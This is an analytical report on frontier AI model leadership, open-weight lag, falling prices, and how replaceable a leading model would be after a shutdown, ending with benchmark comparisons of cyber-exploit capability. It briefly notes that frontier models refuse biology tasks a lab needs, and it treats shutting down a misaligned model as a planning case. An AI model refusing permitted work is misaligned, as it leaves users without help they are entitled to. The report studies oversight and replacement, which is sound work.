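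Neither method predicts how long the follower will take to catch up from now on, which is what matters for a shutdown. In July 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2 was almost 7 points behind GPT-4. Anthropic would have closed that gap in a little over five months at 15 points a year, or in about thirteen months at 6 points a year. It took almost eight months. Converting points to time could not have predicted this, because it depended on when Anthropic would finish and release its next model.

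The scores also change after a model's release, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164. By late October their scores were 169 and 166, though the models had not changed. At the trend of 15 points a year, a three-point shift equals more than two months of progress, so any claim that one developer is "two months ahead" of another deserves some suspicion.

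### The record from GPT-4 to the summer of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from March 14, 2023 to February 29, 2024. No model has come close to this since. Epoch AI counted 17 further leaders by June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. The six longest tenures were:

| Model | Developer | Reached first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
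| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests either that GPT-4 was an outlier that competitors needed a year to match, or that competition has become much fiercer since its release. Both are probably right. Few companies had trained a model of GPT-4's size when it came out, and several more have since learned to do so.

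When a leading model is shut down, only the remaining part of its lead matters. Epoch AI's dated list of leaders implies that on a randomly chosen day between the end of February 2024 and early June 2026, the leading model had on average about a month left in first place. The committee in the AI 2027 scenario took about that long to vote on Agent-4. An official inquiry could easily take longer.

Many of these changes in first place involve margins too small to mean much. In Epoch AI's data from early July 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 was second with 161.0. Their ranges, 158.4 to 170.3 and 158.2 to 169.2, were almost identical. A difference of 0.3 points corresponds to less than one percentage point on a benchmark like WeirdML. When Epoch AI refitted the index for its September analysis, the order reversed, with Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7.

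This reversal involves less than a point, but it greatly changes how long GPT-5.5 Pro led. In the September version, GPT-5.5 Pro led for 47 days, an ordinary length, before Fable 5 overtook it on June 9. If Fable 5 had remained slightly behind, GPT-5.5 Pro would still have been first on September 1, more than 18 weeks after its release, and would have had the longest lead of any model since GPT-4.

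Even GPT-4, which led for a year, lost first place only narrowly. The September figures put Claude 3 Opus at 126.5 points and GPT-4 at 126.2, and both models have ranges several points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and notes that several tenures would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

A simple way to test this is to require a new leader to beat the old one by at least two points. On the September list, this rule leaves 9 leaders after GPT-4 instead of 17 and raises the median tenure from seven weeks to about 15. GPT-4 would have led for 14 months. The two-point threshold is arbitrary, and two models fell within 0.05 points of it. Still, the result suggests that the seven-week median reflects how often developers release slightly better models as much as how long a real advantage lasts.

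The evidence for an indispensable model is mixed. A clear advantage seems to last a few months, which is long enough to cover many decisions about a shutdown. But models that held first place only briefly did so because close alternatives were available, and a model that leads by 0.3 points is not hard to replace, however long it stays in first place.

### The same three developers

Of the 17 changes in first place on Epoch AI's September list, eight were a developer overtaking its own earlier model. OpenAI did this three times in a row in early 2026. Counting by developer instead of by model gives much longer tenures:

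| Developer in first place | Period | Weeks | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 – February 2024 | 50 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | February – April 2024 | 6 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | April – June 2024 | 10 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | June – September 2024 | 12 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | September 2024 – March 2025 | 29 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | March – April 2025 | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
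| OpenAI | April – November 2025 | 31 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | November – December 2025 | 3 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | December 2025 – June 2026 | 26 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

OpenAI was in first place on 86 percent of the days in this period. On a random day after February 2024, the leading developer had an average of more than eleven weeks left in first place, compared with a month for the leading model.

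The reason for the shutdown determines which of the two figures applies. If one model picked up a bad aim in an unlucky training run, its developer can fix the problem in the next model, and users may have to wait only a few weeks. If the developer's methods are at fault, nobody should trust its next model either, so users have to wait until a different developer catches up.

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear in the table, even though the lead changes every few weeks. The timing of releases explains this. Suppose two developers progress at the same speed and each releases a model every 14 weeks, one halfway through the other's cycle. A new leader then appears every seven weeks. At 14 points a year, each new leader beats the previous one by about two points, which is close to the usual margin in Epoch AI's list. The two can keep trading the lead for as long as both maintain that pace.

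A third developer that progressed at the same speed as these two, but three months behind them, would not lead, because by the time it reached any given level the other two would have moved past it. It could take first place only by releasing a model when neither of the others had released anything for three months. So frequent changes of leader do not show that a newcomer could take the lead.

The leader has therefore usually had only one or two close competitors. If an order covers only one of these companies, its customers can switch to another, but if a government stops all of them, or their models share the same flaw, the next best alternative is further behind.

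### The autumn of 2026

The jumps in the last months of 2026 were larger than earlier ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. By October 23, Claude Opus 5.5 had matched its score, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, was one point behind. Gemini 4 Argon brought Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February. On November 9, Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points.

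| Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | level with Fable 5.2 in late November |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |

Fable 5.2's score was about five months ahead of Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models. That trend, fitted to data from September 1, predicted a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90 percent chance that the next leader would score between roughly 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this score is just one data point.

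There was some reason to expect such a jump to produce a long lead. The two largest jumps after GPT-4 in Epoch AI's list, each more than six points, came from o1-mini and o1, which then held the lead longest. A competitor five points behind and improving at 14 points a year would need about four months to catch up.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described them as the top two models on the ECI on November 17, and by late November they were level. OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly ready when Fable 5.2 came out, because a frontier model takes longer than eight days to build. Fable 5.2's sole lead therefore reflects the gap between two launch dates more than any difference in what the companies could do.

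The earlier tenures of 2026 show that a lead's length has little to do with its size. Fable 5 was still first in the September 1 data, twelve weeks after its release, although its initial advantage was less than one point. GPT-6 Astra then held first place for more than nine weeks, but shared it with Opus 5.5 for part of that time. Both tenures are longer than the seven-week median, but the largest advantage of the year was also the shortest-lived, and three leads are too few to establish whether leads are getting longer or shorter.

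Other indexes differ on which model led. In early September, when Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra first, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed it five points below Fable 5.1 and no higher than OpenAI's previous model. The two indexes use different scales, so those five points are not comparable with ECI points. By November the two rankings were closer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5.

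### A lead in one field

Artificial Analysis's results also show that models with close overall rankings can have different strengths. GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 in scientific research workflows, robotics and building interactive 3D scenes, but trailed it in physics reasoning and factual knowledge. A physicist and a robotics engineer might therefore disagree about which model they would least want to lose.

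The clearest case is software engineering, where OpenAI's models have been weaker than their overall rank suggests. Epoch AI also publishes its index for single fields, scaled so that a model scoring 170 in mathematics does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general score of 170 would be expected to. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it in software engineering, 164 to 167. On a coding benchmark with a slope of 0.21 where Astra scored 50 percent, that three-point gap would give Fable 5.1 about 65 percent. Fable 5.1 also led Astra in Artificial Analysis's test of coding agents, 70 to 67.

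The next generation of models showed the same pattern on GDPx, the benchmark of hard professional tasks. Kan and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, named GPT-6.2 Astra the overall winner, about three percentage points ahead of Fable 5.2, and in the same headline called it bad at software engineering. Gemini 4 Neon came sixth overall but was the best model in biology. Kan and colleagues suspect this is because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refuse more biology tasks. A refusal is about as unhelpful as a failure to a laboratory that needs the work done, so Neon may still be the model it would miss most.

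An average can hide such cases. GDPx covers eleven fields, from chip design to law. If all of them counted equally, a model that was 20 percentage points ahead in one field and level in the other ten would lead by less than two points overall. That is smaller than the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2, so a model could be irreplaceable for chip designers and still rank second or third.

GDPx also separates the top two models from the rest more sharply than the ECI does. Kan and colleagues describe Astra and Fable as "decisively above all other models in terms of raw intelligence", and Astra's score is almost 1.8 times that of the best model from any other company. Most models fail most of the tasks, so the benchmark picks up differences at the top that easier tests miss. But Astra leads Fable by only about six of the 206 tasks, which is weak evidence for ranking one above the other.

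The lead on GDPx has changed as quickly as on the ECI. Opus 5.5 had the highest score when Kan and colleagues launched the benchmark on November 1, but Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had both outscored it less than four weeks later.

A lead also matters little if the best model still falls short of the standard a task requires. Hong gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organization sets for its employees. Someone who would accept only work of that standard would lose nothing if the best model disappeared, because they couldn't have used its work anyway. Most users are less strict and would accept a draft that a person can finish.

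### Models missing from the record

All these figures describe the public frontier. Models that developers hold back or release only to selected partners affect the gap, the lag and the tenure in different ways.

For the lag, the effect is easy to calculate:

**public lag = real lag + follower's delay − leader's delay**

A delay here is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose a follower finishes a comparable model four months after the leader. If the leader waits three months to release its model and the follower releases at once, the public lag is one month. If the leader waits five months, the follower releases first and appears to be the leader. If both wait equally long, the public lag is the true four months.

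Anthropic may well have had the most capable model in the world for two months in the spring of 2026 without appearing at the top of Epoch AI's main index. In April, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, which used it to find and fix software flaws, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI has no general score for the model, so its main index shows OpenAI in the lead from December 2025 until Fable 5 came out in June. On the cybersecurity version of the index, however, Mythos Preview scored three points above GPT-5.5, OpenAI's standard model at the time.

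Limited releases also make release dates ambiguous. Gemini 4 Argon went to partners on September 30, two weeks before the public could use it, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations first. A two-week error is large when the median tenure is seven weeks.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress, 29 points a year, is higher than Anthropic's published figure, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated from the same data that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR added other developers' models. METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been behind in 2025 and part of its speedup may have been catching up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other developers may have tuned their earlier models more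 closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low.

If the faster pace is real, a competitor that also speeds up needs less time to close a lead of a given number of points. If only the leader speeds up, its lead grows. The public record doesn't yet show which is happening, because the relevant models are on the developers' own servers.

When a developer's staff compare an unreleased suspect model with the next best one, the gap may be one that no public index has measured. A competitor's released model could be well behind the suspect model, and the competitor's unreleased model is not for sale.

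## How far followers trail and what has become cheap

If the best model goes offline and no other frontier model is for sale, its users can still fall back on the models below the frontier. The business argument is that those models are commodities. This is nearly true of the capabilities the leaders had a year ago, but much less true of those they reached last month.

Open-weight models are the safest fallback, because nobody can withdraw them once people have copies. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the most capable models by an average of three months, or about seven ECI points. In May 2026, it put the average gap since January at four months and eight points, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

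Most leading open-weight models are now Chinese, but the average lag is longer for Chinese models than for open-weight models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. This is partly because the average includes the early years, when Chinese developers were further behind and the best open-weight models came from the American company Meta.

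*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures. For each open-weight model, it finds when a public closed model first scored as high on an index from Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, whose level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so a model's lag is shortest on the day it is released.

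### Public and private tests

Open-weight models trail closed ones by about twice as long on tests whose questions are secret. On 17 benchmarks in 2026, they were four to six months behind on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private ones. The lag is measured at many scores on each benchmark, as the time between a closed model first passing a score, such as 50 percent, and an open-weight model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later.

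The most likely reason for the difference is that developers can train for a public test. The test questions may end up in the training data, or a developer may build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Either way, the model's score improves more than its ability to do unfamiliar work. Closed developers can do this too, but the pattern suggests that open-weight developers do it more.

Some of the difference may come from flaws in the private tests. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped its models reach high scores sooner. Even so, anyone who needs a replacement for unusual work should probably expect a lag closer to eight months than four. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag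 of about seven months for one unusual task, spotting mistakes in the assembly of IKEA furniture from photos, and six to seven months for cybersecurity.

| Followers | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, October 2025 | ECI | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models, 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
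| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3, 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, December 3, 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 177 days |
| Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months (range 4–14) |

It is not clear whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of these models into three eras and measures how long open-weight developers took to match the first closed model of each. That time roughly halved from one era to the next, to about five or six months in the current era of AI agents. On the 17 benchmarks, however, the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. The two findings are compatible because an open model can match the first closed model of an era and still trail the current leader. When Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.7.

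### Matching an old score and matching today's leader

Most of the lags in the table are *backward-looking*, meaning they measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. A *forward-looking* lag is the time from a leader's release until a follower matches it, so for today's leader it can only be forecast.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimated both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026. Kimi K3's estimated ECI score was 155.5, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from February, so looking backward it was about five months behind. The model it had to catch up to was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had an estimated score of 161 and was released to selected partners on April 7. At its usual pace of just under 14 points a year, Moonshot would reach 161 around December 23, eight and a half months after Mythos Preview's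 release.

The two lags would be equal if leader and follower improved steadily at the same pace. The forward-looking lag was longer because Mythos Preview jumped above the earlier trend. The forecast now looks slightly too pessimistic. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out seven months after Mythos Preview and scored higher on Raschka's index than Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview. The two indexes may not agree, though.

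In a shutdown, the backward-looking lag shows what users would fall back to, and the forward-looking lag helps to show how long they would have to use it. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5.2 on December 3, customers who could use only open-weight models would have gone back to roughly the level of the best public model of early September. Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 within 148 days of Fable 5's release. If Fable 5.2 takes as long to match, those customers would have to wait another four months, until early April 2027. A claim that open-weight models are "three months behind" does not include that wait.

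A follower can also match the leader at one kind of work long before it matches it overall. Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's main index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. Kimi K3 was about as good as Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. But it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on the research-level mathematics of FrontierMath. Switching to Kimi K3 in July would therefore have made little difference to a chip programmer but set a mathematician back more than half a year.

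### What has become cheap

The best evidence for commoditization is the falling price of a fixed level of capability. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games falls 13-fold every year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

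The price of a new level of capability falls fastest at the start, by about 66 percent a quarter. If that rate holds for two quarters, a level that was new in January costs about a ninth as much in July. After two years, the decline slows to 32 percent a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may be able to charge a premium for a new level only briefly, before competition and better technology bring the price down.

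However, o3 and Luna are both OpenAI models. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) argues that open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies are also making their older levels of capability cheaper. If a developer has to withdraw only its best model, customers can do ordinary work with one of its cheaper ones, but these are no substitute if nobody trusts the developer's training methods.

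Other estimates of the price decline are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result falls five- to tenfold a year, and that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more costly models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked the listed prices of more than 3,000 models and found that, adjusted for quality, they fell by only about half in a year. The price per completed task did not fall at all, because reasoning models produce much more text for each answer. Epoch AI's 13-fold fall describes customers who always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough, and many customers don't switch.

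Benchmarks may also make small, cheap models look better than they are. Developers often train these models to imitate larger ones, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that such models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general. Some of the measured fall in price may therefore come from lower quality that the benchmarks miss.

### Using the best model less without needing it less

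Amazon's cheap model Ergo can replace a more capable one on some coding tasks but not all. The Rundown AI reported in December 2026 that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. If Opus can do everything Ergo can, and automatic tests reveal which attempts have failed, a company could give every task to Ergo first and pass only the failures to Opus. Opus would then receive 35 of every 100 tasks, and the company would spend 55 percent less than if it sent them all to Opus.

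But Ergo still can't do 20 of those 35 tasks, and Opus can. If Opus disappeared, the company could no longer do those 20 tasks, whether or not it had been using Ergo for the rest. So a fall in the best model's share of usage, often cited in the business argument, doesn't show that the model has a substitute. Customers may only have stopped using it for work that never needed it.

Many American companies seem to be moving work to cheaper models. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, covered by The Record, describes companies adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. These include start-ups and large companies, among them Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs warn that removing these models later would take years. They want to restrict Chinese models, so they may be overstating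 the difficulty, but if they are even partly right, cheap models can be hard to replace too.

### Near the frontier, followers charge more

Followers become more expensive as they get closer to the frontier. Developers charge for text by the *token*, which is a short word or part of a longer one. When DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, it cost about one twenty-seventh as much per token as OpenAI's o1-preview. Eighteen months later, Moonshot priced Kimi K3 at about half as much as OpenAI's best model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running all the tests in Artificial Analysis's main index.

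| Model | Price per million tokens written | Cost of running the whole index | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3 wrote about twice as many tokens as the median model, which reduced its price advantage. It was only 29 percent cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol and half as fast. The very cheap models, GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5, were slightly less capable. In the summer of 2026, a customer could therefore save almost 90 percent by accepting a weaker model than Fable 5, but much less by choosing one close to it in capability.

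Investors seem to have seen Kimi K3 mainly as a competitor to other followers. In the days around its announcement, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu AI (which makes GLM) and MiniMax fell by 35 and 17 percent, while futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 2 and 5 percent. Those futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and may not be reliable, and there was plenty of other market news that week. Still, if investors had expected Kimi K3 to replace Claude, the Anthropic futures should have fallen much further.

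Moonshot soon had to pause new subscriptions because it did not have enough computers to meet demand for the model. A shutdown could cause the same shortage on a larger scale. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but running a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a great deal of hardware, and the withdrawn model's customers would all be looking for that hardware at once.

### Whether customers move

Anthropic and OpenAI lead by a wide margin in revenue, but open-weight models are heavily used. In *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026, Stewart put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion. Six leading Chinese AI companies made about $11 billion between them. But Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for other businesses, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the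 end of March. Heavy usage can bring in little revenue because tokens from open-weight models are so cheap, and because a developer may earn nothing when another company runs its model.

Cheap models have grown mostly without displacing expensive ones. In the 18 months after DeepSeek-R1's release, use of open-weight models rose sharply, but use of closed models grew too, according to Taboga. Much of the cheap usage was probably work that nobody would have paid frontier prices for.

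Customers move quickly when a better model appears, but often to the next model from the same developer. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied daily usage on the marketplace OpenRouter from January to April 2025. New models gained most of their users within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell at once, but use of the competing models Fradkin examined did not noticeably change. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored 73 percent on a coding benchmark where Claude scored 60, and it was cheaper, but customers still used Claude more. The comparison is a little unfair to Google because it limited how much people could use the first version.

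Fradkin suggests that customers may have stayed loyal to Claude because it was better in ways the benchmark missed, because it worked better with particular coding tools, or because they trusted the brand. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

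If customers use Claude because it is better at the work, a shutdown would take away that advantage until another model catches up, but if they are merely used to its software, they would lose only the time and money it takes to switch. Revenue combines the two, so we can't tell from Anthropic's $65 billion how much its customers would lose without its best model. Fradkin also found that popular apps used several models at the same time, which should make switching easier because those apps are already connected to other models.

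*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, found that total demand responds only weakly to price. Businesses with critical tasks pay for expensive models, while hobbyists choose cheap ones. Many open-weight models cost almost nothing but have few users because they are not quite reliable enough. The study concludes that models are "not yet a commodity", which fits the idea that many tasks have a threshold. But all of this evidence comes from people choosing among available models, and someone who pays extra for Claude may find GPT adequate if Claude disappears.

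### Why followers catch up and what holds them back

Followers have much less computing power than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with so much less can stay within months of the frontier.

One way followers catch up is by copying ideas. Researchers publish, talk to each other and change employers, and once one company has shown that something works, others know it is worth attempting. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But copying helps the leaders too, since they can read their competitors' papers and hire their staff. Even a follower that understood a new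 method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving.

Followers gain more from training on the leaders' outputs, which the industry loosely calls *distillation*. A developer collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. By one estimate, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, far more than the roughly 4 billion that can be enough to pass on much of a model's reasoning ability. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold but does not remove it. Distillation works less well when the model being trained is smaller, and a model still needs a lot of practice of its own to become good at long tasks.

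The gap in computing power between US and Chinese developers may be growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending is growing fourfold a year. A large data center in Inner Mongolia that uses chips from the Chinese company Huawei has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. US export controls make it hard for Chinese developers to close the gap by buying better chips, although they can rent or smuggle some.

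Distillation also makes it harder to predict from past lags what would happen after a shutdown, because those lags come from a period when followers could keep learning from the leader's newest model. If its developer withdrew that model or kept it for internal use, followers would lose some of that help and might take longer to catch up. A follower that had already trained on the model's answers might also have picked up some of its faults. If the model was shut down for misalignment, users would have to check the follower for those faults before treating it as a safe replacement.

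## Cyber operations: how large one developer's lead was and how fast it shrank

The best-documented case of one developer pulling far ahead in a single field is in cybersecurity. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not sell to the public because the model was so good at breaking into software. Government institutes, academics and competitors have since tested it or measured other models against it, so its lead is easier to date than most.

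### Why Anthropic restricted the model

In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. One of them had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model until then, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands and could also write programs to exploit them.

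Such a model can be used both to repair software and to attack it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, expected other companies to release something similar within six to 18 months. Anthropic wanted defenders to use that time to fix as much as they could, so it gave the model to more than 40 organizations, with up to $100 million in free usage. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, joined a defensive program called Project Glasswing. The US National Security Agency also used Mythos.

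Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that the program later grew to about 200 organizations. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that people often treated as one in the public debate about Mythos. *Vulnerability discovery* means finding a weakness in software. *Exploit development* means building something that uses a known weakness to make the software do what its owner never allowed, such as releasing files or running an outsider's commands.

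An attacker needs to be able to find flaws and exploit them, while a defender mostly needs to find them, because a programmer can usually repair a flaw without exploiting it. A working exploit still helps defenders, because it proves that the flaw is real and shows how much damage it could do.

Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, but Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's main concern was the model's ability to turn them into complete attacks.

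### How far ahead it was

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a cyber version of its capabilities index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of one to five months.

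Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, but its lead over OpenAI was smaller because OpenAI was ahead of the trend too. On the trend line, a score like Mythos Preview's was due in early November and one like GPT-5.5's in late July, about three and a half months earlier. Even that may overstate the lead. In the October version of the index, according to Mantell and Stewart, Mythos Preview had 165 points and GPT-5.5 had 162. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 157 in March, so OpenAI had gained five points in a single release and needed three more to catch up.

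The lead was much wider on the hardest exploit tests. ExploitBench uses 41 since-repaired flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. It awards up to 16 points for progress toward a complete exploit, and at the highest level the attacker can run any command. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. According to Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 managed those two only with special software around the model. With the benchmark's standard software, no model except Mythos Preview reached the highest level.

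A second benchmark, ExploitGym, tests models on 898 security flaws, with a two-hour limit for each. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of them, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, which was only two months older. Epoch AI assumes that about 584 of the flaws can be exploited, which puts Mythos Preview's success rate on those at roughly 27 percent.

### Why early comparisons found a tie

Many people believed in the spring that GPT-5.5 was just as good, and they had evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a respected government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds simulated company networks for AI agents to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps to take over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

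Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Weeks later, GPT-5.5 also completed every step in three of ten attempts. A typical headline was The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

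However, AISI had tested a version of Mythos Preview from partway through its development, and Epoch AI explains that Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. AISI later obtained a newer version, which finished the 32-step network in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version also finished a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

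The other problem was that many of the tests had become too easy to show a difference between the two models. AISI has a set of narrower tasks, each testing one skill, such as working out what an unfamiliar program does. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, even though AISI limited how much text the models could produce.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
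|---|---|---|
| AISI expert-level tasks (early version) | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| AISI 32-step network (early version) | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| AISI 32-step network (newer version) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| US government hacking challenges | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| US government run of ExploitBench | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| ExploitBench leaderboard, highest level reached | 21 of 41 | 2 of 41 |

The first row comes from Slashdot, a technology news site. The two US government rows come from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart.

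CAISI's hacking challenges are hard enough to separate the models, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better on them than Mythos Preview, though the difference could be chance. The tie was therefore partly real, since GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview at many cybersecurity skills, but it was clearly worse at building complete exploits. The exploit gap was about 27 percentage points on the ExploitBench leaderboard and about 17 when CAISI ran both models on its own version of the test.

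### Flaws that other models could find

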